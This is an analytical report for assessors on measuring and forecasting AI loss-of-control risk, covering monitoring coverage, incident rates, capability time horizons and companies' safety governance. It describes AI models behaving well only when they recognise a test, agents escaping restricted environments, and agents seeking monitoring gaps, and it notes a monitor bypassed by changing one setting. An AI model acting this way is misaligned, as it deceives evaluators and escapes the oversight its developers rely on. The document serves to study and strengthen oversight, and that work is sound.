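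A model's ability to recognise tests weakens a reassuring result much more than an alarming one. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model tends to escape its restrictions. The assessor runs a test that would reveal this tendency, if present, 80% of the time and never gives a false positive. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 5%. But if the model usually recognises the test and behaves well, so that the test would reveal the tendency only 10% of the time, the same result lowers the chance only to about 18%. An escape attempt during the test would be strong evidence in either case.

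More realistic tests can better predict how a model will behave in real use. OpenAI's researchers took real, anonymised conversations with an older model and had a newer one rewrite the next response. They tested this method on four models in the GPT-5 series, using roughly 1.3 million conversations. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed significantly between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for standard tests and about 50% expected from guessing. For one of the models, GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before they saw any data from real use, which makes the result more convincing.

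But this method examines single responses in ordinary conversations, whereas problems with agents often develop over hours of work. It also can't rule out very rare behaviour, since something that never happened in 1.3 million conversations could still happen about twice in every million. A clean result from any of these tests should therefore count for less than evidence that the developer would catch a model that misbehaved.

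### Measuring safeguards

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) examines how a developer could lose control of coding agents that it uses internally. The team, which included researchers from Oxford University and SaferAI, analysed a generic developer reconstructed from public documents. They recommend that developers regularly disclose their monitoring coverage, the delay between an alert and an intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code compared with the capacity to review it.

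These figures mean little without a clear denominator. The table below gives possible definitions and also defines a measure for unresolved security findings. Its time limits are illustrative.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Agent actions that a monitor checked | All agent actions, including those in training and tests | The developer doesn't count activity that it fails to log |
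| Timely review | Serious alerts that a person reviewed within 30 minutes | All serious alerts | Reviewers close alerts without investigating them |
| Overdue security findings | Serious findings that are still unresolved after 30 days | All unresolved serious findings | Staff reclassify old findings as minor |
| Old permission exceptions | Exceptions that have lasted more than 90 days | All exceptions in force | Managers turn exceptions into standard policy |
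| Review load | Code changes that agents submit in a week | Hours that reviewers have for them | Reviewers keep up by reading less carefully |

Coverage is the most important of these, since a company can't respond to activity it doesn't see, but it is easy to misread. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement from March 2026 that it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so monitoring nearly all internal coding traffic offered little protection.

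OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, by late October the monitoring covered all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and every evaluation and reinforcement learning run with models at least as capable as Astra. For other models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covered "most workloads". An assessor should ask what the remaining workloads are and why OpenAI doesn't monitor them.

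Even 99.9% coverage leaves 1,000 unmonitored actions in every million, and an agent trying to avoid monitoring may seek out the gaps. The assessor should therefore test the coverage figure by trying to get round the monitor, as METR did at Anthropic. The assessor should also keep checking, because managers will be tempted to trim monitoring to save computing power. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

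Review delay has several parts, and it helps to measure each separately. On 20 September 2026, a configuration error gave an OpenAI model in training limited internet access. OpenAI says that its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the company has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These figures are the company's own, and one fast response doesn't show what usually happens. An assessor should ask for the slowest 5% of responses, including those at night and on weekends.

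How much delay in monitoring is acceptable depends on what an agent can do in the meantime. Carlucci and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both described monitoring coding agents after a session had ended, so a warning could arrive after a colleague had accepted the agent's code. They also note that human review was limited at Anthropic, where staff read roughly 30 summaries of flagged activity a week. If agent use grew tenfold and staff still read 30 summaries a week, the share of activity they examined would fall by 90%.

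### How safeguards wear down

Safeguards can also weaken without anything breaking. Carlucci and colleagues describe a plausible case in which staff grant more permission exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keep the same review requirements while the volume of agent-written code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but they all respond to the same pressure for speed and reduce safety. An assessor who looks at one measure at a time could find every change too small to matter. A slight decline in four out of five measures in the same quarter is more worrying than a large fall in one of them for a known reason.

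A new model can undo the safeguards much faster. The developer tuned its monitor to the old model's behaviour, and the new one may behave differently from its first day. Coverage could stay at 99.9% while the monitor misses far more of the behaviour it is meant to catch. The assessor should therefore treat earlier measurements of a monitor's accuracy as out of date after any major model change.

Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they have not shown that this kind of decline is happening at any company. Their analysis of gradual decline also assumes that no agent is deliberately working against the controls. If one were, safeguards could fail faster than the measures indicate. To avoid helping attackers, they propose publishing only summary figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor.

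### Reviews between stages

Safety reviews are another safeguard that an assessor can measure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments. During internal deployment, staff can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. IT之家 notes that OpenAI then relies more on real-time monitoring and the model's good behaviour.

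The move from research to internal deployment deserves the closest attention in a six-month forecast of loss of control, because the model gains access and loses isolation, often long before the public knows it exists. An assessor can count how many models made this move with a completed review, and how many reviews led to a delay or tighter restrictions. If 20 reviews in a row changed nothing, the models may all have been safe, or the reviewers may approve everything they receive. Reading a few of the review files should help show which.

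Assessors could soon have more to check during training too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration. For now, an assessor could at least check whether the developer wrote the documentation before or after continuing the run.

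### Why raw incident counts mislead

Incidents are the most direct evidence that safeguards have failed. Near misses, in which a safeguard worked before anyone came to harm, are more common, so assessors can learn more from them. Assessors should grade them by how many barriers the agent got through. An attempt stopped by the first barrier is mainly evidence about the model, while one stopped only by the third is also evidence that the first two don't work.

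California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control", ITPro reports. That number doesn't show whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals unless we also know how much OpenAI's agents ran and how thoroughly the company looked for problems. The invented example below compares two developers over six months.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that agents ran | 2 million | 5 million |
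| Incidents that happened | 80 | 100 |
| Share that the developer detected | 25% | 90% |
| Incidents recorded | 20 | 90 |
| Recorded incidents per million agent-hours | 10 | 18 |
| Actual incidents per million agent-hours | 40 | 20 |

A's agents cause twice as many incidents per hour as B's, but A misses most of them, so B looks worse. B's raw count of recorded incidents is more than four times A's, and dividing by agent-hours narrows the difference without reversing it.

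An assessor sees only recorded incidents, so the detection rate has to come from a test. One method is to stage harmless incidents without telling the monitoring team and count how many it catches. If A's team catches 5 out of 20, the best estimate of its detection rate is 25%, and dividing A's 10 recorded incidents per million hours by 25% gives the correct figure of 40. But with only 20 staged incidents, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%, which puts the real figure between about 20 and 115, so A might be no worse than B. With 200 staged incidents and 50 caught, the range for the real figure narrows to between about 32 and 52. Staged incidents may also be easier to spot than real ones, in which case even the corrected figure would be too low.

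An agent-hour in a sealed test environment offers far fewer opportunities for harm than one with internet access and company passwords, so the assessor should calculate separate rates for each.

An assessor who marked OpenAI down for recording more incidents after it widened its monitoring would give every developer a reason to monitor less carefully. When monitoring expands, the assessor should start a new baseline and, where old logs survive, run the new monitor over them to make the periods comparable. The assessor could also track the share of serious incidents that outsiders noticed first, which would rise if a developer monitored less carefully.

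## Medium-horizon indicators: will safeguards be ready in time

Most of the models that will matter 6 to 24 months from now don't exist yet, and neither do some of the safeguards against them. The assessor has to estimate which will arrive first. The safety margin expresses the answer as a length of time:

**Safety margin = expected time until a model reaches the capability threshold − time the developer needs to put adequate safeguards in place**

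A negative margin means the developer would have the dangerous model for a while without adequate protection, unless it slowed down. The first period should end when the developer starts using the model internally, since agents can escape long before a release.

### Measuring capability in hours

Assessors can estimate the first period by extending a trend in METR's time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR runs each model on more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it has paid skilled people to make timed attempts at most of them. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

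A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than regular staff would.

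METR publishes a shorter 80% horizon alongside the 50% one, and the choice between them should depend on the danger being assessed. An agent trying to escape its restrictions may be able to try many times and needs to succeed only once, so even the 50% horizon may understate the threat. A company that wants agents to replace its researchers needs them to be much more reliable.

### From 12 hours to 40

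If the present horizon is *h* and it doubles every *D* days, then after *t* days it will be *h* × 2^(*t*/*D*). Setting this equal to the threshold *T* and solving for *t* gives:

**t = D × log2(T/h)**

Suppose the best model has a 12-hour horizon, and experts think agents with a 40-hour horizon would need stronger safeguards. Getting from 12 to 40 hours takes log2(40/12), or about 1.74, doublings. In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times, each fitted to a different period.

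| Period that METR fitted | Doubling time | Time from 12 to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 155 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 228 days |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 341 days |

The same organisation's data therefore put the threshold either five or eleven months away. If the safeguards take eight months, the assessor would give a warning under the first two trends but not under the third.

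The example is close to a real case. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early February 2026. From that release, the three trends would have predicted a 40-hour model around 10 July 2026, 21 September 2026 and 12 January 2027. METR couldn't have confirmed any of these dates with its set of tasks, because it considers the set unreliable for measurements above 16 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

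On 20 November, METR published results from a newer set of much longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. OpenAI was already assessing Astra's hacking skills on 7 August. An assessor who used the 2019 trend would therefore have expected models to reach the 40-hour threshold about five months too late. The comparison is rough, since the tasks have changed and an earlier model may have reached 40 hours first, but it is evidence against relying on the long-run trend.

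The starting point is as uncertain as the doubling time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra notes that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, a model at 5.3 hours would need 382 days to reach 40 hours, while a model at 66 hours would already have passed that mark.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. METR's January update enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, which was the main reason its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

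The formula also assumes a constant doubling time. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of time horizons, says that growth will probably speed up eventually but that there is little data on how. A speed-up would matter little over short periods, so the formula is more reliable six months ahead than two years ahead. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting at 131 days, going from 12 to 40 hours would take only about ten days less than the formula predicts. Over five doublings, the difference would be about four months.

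The developer should probably base the warning on the trend since 2023 and report the other two beside it. The 2024 trend is more recent, but it rests on fewer models and METR gave no confidence interval for it. If only the 2024 trend gives a negative margin, the developer should at least start work on the safeguard that will take longest to prepare.

### A warning trend that sped up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used the same method for hacking, and its results show that a trend can change while people are relying on it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, have since substantially exceeded both trends.

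Suppose that in November 2025 an assessor was watching for the horizon to grow eightfold, which takes three doublings. If the horizon doubled every 8 months, it would reach that length in November 2027. At the revised rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, it would do so in January 2027. A developer that had planned its safeguards around the later date would have lost ten months of preparation.

AISI had checked whether its trend depended on any one model. Leaving out any single model kept the doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next two models still broke the trend. This kind of check tests how well the trend fits past models, so it can't detect that progress is about to speed up. AISI says that its trend is not a prediction.

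AISI doesn't know whether the two models reflect a faster trend or a single jump. This is hard to determine from its tasks because only six of them take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. When that happens, an assessor should treat the horizon as at least the length of the longest task, and should not interpret a flat line at the top of the scale as a slowdown.

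Developers can also improve a model without releasing a new one. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had solved before. The assessor should therefore ask for results on the newest internal version.

### When AI does the research

If AI speeds up AI research, past doubling times will overestimate future ones. Anthropic publishes the most direct measure of this, the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the data and projected that Claude would be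 leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027.

The index is a useful early indicator because it may rise before the resulting models appear. But Anthropic rates the work with its own models, and an assessor can't tell from the share how much the work improved the next model. Six months of data are also a weak basis for a forecast that covers more than a year.

The test in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is different. It is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how hard this test is to apply. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a confidential version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible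 that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

When an estimate is that close to a threshold and that uncertain, the developer can honestly report the threshold as either crossed or not crossed. An assessor should treat it as crossed once the plausible range clearly includes it, since waiting for certainty would use up the time the warning is meant to provide.

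METR's 11-week study of Anthropic is the closest thing to an outside check. It found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It found no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

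These results depend heavily on how METR did the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

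The acceleration greatly affects the margin. If growth in horizons speeds up by the same factor as growth in benchmark scores, the 228 days in the earlier example fall to 163 with an acceleration of 1.4, to 120 with 1.9, and to 76 with 3. The assessor should make this correction only if the doubling time comes from data that predate the acceleration, or it will count the same speed-up twice.

### Evidence against strong acceleration

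OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller effect. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), reports that agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI reports for the frontier since late 2024. Agents' working time rose elevenfold, while progress was only about 17% faster. The gains might appear later, in models still in training, but so far they are modest.

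Real research is also harder for agents than benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Choosing what to research takes the same kind of judgement as designing a useful evaluation, so it could become a bottleneck, although METR didn't find one at Anthropic.

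Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the broadest case against the benchmark trends. Using data from inside the companies, he puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for faulty tasks and tools. Benchmark estimates are 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts implied.

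Whether real progress looks slow, however, depends on the success rate used to measure it. OpenAI reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to those figures gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes to 16. Two points per month are too few for a reliable curve, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But the figures suggest that agents succeed much more often on long tasks than they did in March, while remaining unreliable on short ones.

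This eases the worry that agents will soon replace researchers, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because an escape may need to succeed only once.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's analysis, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. The money could have paid for more experiments or staff, in which case the acceleration might end when the spending stops growing.

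Some acceleration at Anthropic seems likely, but its size is very uncertain. Until better evidence appears, an assessor could calculate the margin with accelerations of both 1.2 and 1.9, giving more weight to 1.9 for Anthropic and to 1.2 for OpenAI.

### When the safeguards will be ready

Estimating when safeguards will be ready starts with the developer's own plan. The main public example is Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards against misuse, and policy. One goal is to keep a central record of critical AI development work and use AI to search it for security problems and for misconduct by people or models. This could help Anthropic notice a loss of control. But Anthropic describes these as public goals on which it will grade itself, so it can postpone one without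 breaking a commitment.

In a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish, within weeks, a report on where the company stands against its scaling policy, along with new safety and security measures. An assessor should compare any update with the roadmap's original dates and keep a copy of every version. If a goal disappears between versions, the assessor should count it as late.

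The assessor uses past delays to judge how far to trust the developer's planned dates. For each earlier goal, the assessor divides the time the work took by the time the developer had planned. If six past goals took 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.5 times as long as planned, the median is 1.5, so a safeguard the developer expects to finish in 180 days will probably take about 270.

This calculation should also include unfinished goals. If a developer planned four months for a safeguard and is still working on it after eight, the ratio is at least 2. Leaving out unfinished goals would make the developer look more punctual than it is, because the slowest projects are the most likely to be unfinished.

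A threshold usually requires several safeguards, and the developer is ready only when all of them work. If there are three, each with an 80% chance of being on time, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all three are on time is about 51%. If a staff shortage tends to delay all three together, the chance is higher, but never above 80%.

The developer also should not decide when a safeguard is finished. Anthropic's monitor for internal agents was already running when METR found that changing a single setting could bypass it. An assessor should count a safeguard as ready only after someone who didn't build it has tried to defeat it, and should add time for repairs.

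Effort is a weaker indicator of readiness than finished work. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, but its agents' working time grew much faster. Adding staff also doesn't necessarily get a monitor finished sooner.

### Putting the two halves together

The table below combines the earlier capability dates with the invented safeguard. It shows the margin in days, without any correction for accelerating research.

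| Doubling time | Safeguards on schedule (180 days) | Safeguards with usual delay (270 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | −25 | −115 |
| 131 days | +48 | −42 |
| 196.5 days | +161 | +71 |

With the middle trend and the usual delay, the developer would be six weeks behind, although it could pick the bottom left figure and claim to be more than five months ahead. An assessor should give a warning even though half the figures are positive, because those figures assume either that the safeguard is finished unusually close to schedule or that progress follows a slow trend that recent models have beaten. The developer would still have more than seven months to hire people, simplify the safeguard or postpone a training run by six weeks.

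Changes in the margin are often more informative than its level. If everything goes to plan for a quarter, both periods shrink by about 90 days and the margin stays the same. If the margin falls from +48 to +10 days, either the capabilities are now expected sooner or the safeguards have fallen behind schedule, and the assessor can find out which. Comparing margins between rounds also partly cancels errors that affect every round equally, such as a threshold that is somewhat too high.

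### How well forecasters have done

Extrapolating a trend can't show when the trend will change, so an assessor might also ask people for forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, and AI experts predicted progress on AI benchmarks, among other things. Across four AI questions, superforecasters gave the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. One question was about gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

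Both groups badly underestimated progress, and the people with the best general forecasting records did worse. However, all four questions were about the same boom in AI, so they were not independent tests, and the results are better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size. In 2026 the institute said its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating benchmark progress.

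Specialists who follow the field daily have made the same mistake. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative, and by November the reported horizon was already about 40 hours. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team hadn't expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

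Other forecasts were too high. On Naam's figures, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, overestimated the length of real tasks that AI can complete by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* had said that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot. So forecasters may underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate how useful the models will be. An assessor should ask about the particular result that would make new safeguards necessary, such as a model completing a simulated attack on a defended network, because a general question about AI progress mixes these errors.

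Agreement among forecasters can also mislead. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* recounts that many, including the AI Futures Project and Paul Christiano, revised their timelines after METR's November report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the people most worried about extreme risks form a small circle and that many of their premises are hotly contested. If ten of them change their minds after reading the same heavily redacted report, their agreement rests on one piece of evidence. Structured methods for eliciting judgement can reduce how much forecasters copy each other, but they can't supply the missing evidence.

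Forecasts are still worth collecting each quarter, as long as the assessor scores the old ones. Given their record on benchmarks, the assessor should use them to shorten the estimated time to a capability threshold but not to lengthen it. Experts who expect a dangerous model sooner than the trend suggests may know about a new method that the data don't yet reflect. If they expect it later, the assessor should ask why and keep the warning in place until it has confirmed their reasons.

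## Long-horizon indicators: governance, incentives and kept commitments

Forecasts of particular models and safeguards are of little use more than two years ahead, but the way a company makes decisions usually changes more slowly. If its managers can now overrule everyone who objects to a risky training run, they can probably still do so in three years.

Features like this can contribute to an incident indirectly, by making a company more likely to accept a danger it would otherwise have dealt with. The table gives plausible paths from each feature to a loss of control.

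| Feature | How it could lead to a loss of control | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release or training run | Managers go ahead despite an objection, and nobody can overrule them | Who can say no, and who can dismiss that person |
| Financial pressure | The company can't afford a delay, so it cuts testing or monitoring | Months of cash left, and any funding that depends on a release date |
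| Share of resources for safety and security | Safeguards fall further behind capabilities each year | Share of staff and computing power, under a fixed definition |
| Protection for staff who raise concerns | Managers and outsiders learn of a danger too late | Retaliation complaints and anonymous staff surveys |
| Departures of safety staff | The company loses people who understood the safeguards | Departure rate compared with other researchers, and reasons for leaving |
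| Kept commitments | The company loosens a rule before it would have stopped anything | Every change of wording, with its date and the reason given |

### Who can say no

Most developers have a procedure for approving a release, but few give anyone independent power to block one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that ten of twelve frameworks scored at least 50% for their rules for deciding whether to proceed. It also found that only three companies had oversight by a board-level risk committee, and that eight scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk.

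At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can then review their decision, and the board can reverse it. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing the leaders' power to override the advisory group. The institute also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

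Loss of control can begin during training or internal use, so an assessor should also ask who can stop a training run or cut off agents' access. That authority means more if the person holding it has some job security, because a risk officer may hesitate to overrule a chief executive who can dismiss them at will.

### Money and safety spending

Financial pressure is hard to observe from outside, but a company's legal form is easier to check. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, a form that commits a company to a public benefit as well as profit. Legal form doesn't show whether a company can afford to delay a release, so an assessor with inside access should ask how long its cash will last and whether investors can withhold money if a model is late.

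Companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute doesn't grade it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would give outsiders a figure to check.

The share of resources devoted to safety is more informative than the amount. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers and 450 others. If it doubles the first group and triples the second, it can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety staff, although their share has fallen from 10% to about 7%. The assessor also has to keep the definition of safety work fixed, because managers could relabel ordinary product work as safety.

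### Staff who speak up and staff who leave

Employees often know about a problem before anyone else. The Future of Life Institute scores companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on each of 29 criteria. Anthropic averages 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, while xAI averages 1.0 and the other four 0.5 or less. All nine score zero for monitoring for retaliation during the year after an investigation. The institute also gives a zero where it found no information, so some companies may have protections they haven't disclosed.

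A good policy doesn't guarantee that people feel safe using it. Meta has a reasonable policy, but the institute's reviewers criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The institute's description of best practice suggests better measures, such as an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and the absence of credible retaliation cases in the past 24 months. Outside evaluators with access to staff could run the survey.

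Departures from a safety team are hard to interpret because a high count can occur by chance. Suppose a team of 40 people normally loses 10% of its members a year. If people leave independently of one another, it would lose eight or more in about 4% of years. An assessor watching six such teams would see this happen to at least one of them in about 23% of years, even if nothing was wrong. Reasons for leaving are therefore more useful than the count, since two people leaving because managers ignored their warnings is more worrying than eight leaving to start a company.

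### Anthropic's withdrawn pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original pledge, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

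The pledge always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

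On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge altogether. Anthropic (2026) explains that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Anthropic adds that politics had shifted towards competitiveness, and that a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

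Anthropic also argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise its commitments.

Critics saw Anthropic's new policy as a retreat. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers wrote that it "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pause pledges. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the review panel, said that companies now plan to release systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That is a harsh reading, but the policy does let Anthropic deploy a model after reporting that the risk is unacceptably high.

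Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover some internal models, though they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

Anthropic's reasons are serious, but they also support the critics' main worry. If competition was enough to make the company drop this pledge, it could make the company drop others. Anthropic's explanation is therefore useful evidence about its incentives, even for someone who thinks the decision was right.

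### How to code the change

An assessor only needs to compare the old and new policies clause by clause, not settle whether Anthropic acted in good faith.

| Subject | Old policy | New policy | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause if safeguards weren't ready, with an exception | No pledge to pause | Looser |
| Protection against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment at a higher capability level | A recommendation for the whole industry | Looser |
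| Automated AI research | Extra duties once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Extra duties once AI doubles the pace of progress | Looser |
| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required, with an exception | Required whatever rivals do | Tighter |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Regular reports on overall risk | Tighter |

The assessor should record restraints and disclosure separately rather than add up these codes, because a report can't stop a dangerous model. Anthropic improved its disclosure and kept its existing safeguards, but considerably weakened its restraints on future models.

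The timing of a change can also suggest why a company made it. A company that loosens a rule years before it could apply may be doing so because it learned something, while one that loosens a rule just before a release probably wants to avoid it. Anthropic said it was acting before it reached the higher capability levels. But six months later, its confidential central estimate was just below the new threshold for AI research, so the change came shortly before the old rules were likely to matter.

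The assessor should also note whether the company explained the change. Anthropic published its reasoning at length. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists these xAI changes among those made without clear justification. An explanation lets outsiders challenge the decision, but it doesn't make the remaining rule stronger.

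A developer can make its record look better by withdrawing commitments it would otherwise break. Suppose 20 commitments are due this year and the developer keeps 18 and breaks two, a rate of 90%. If it had withdrawn those two before they were due, it could claim to have kept all 18. The assessor should fix the list at the start of the year and, in the second case, report 18 kept, none broken and two withdrawn.

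### Scoring 12 safety frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, did the study of 12 frameworks. They took their 65 criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the whole process. Each area counts for a quarter of the total. Within each area, the researchers weighted each criterion by how important they thought it was.

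The researchers scored every criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and gave less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm promises. One researcher scored governance and another scored the other three areas. Two more then checked the scores for consistency.

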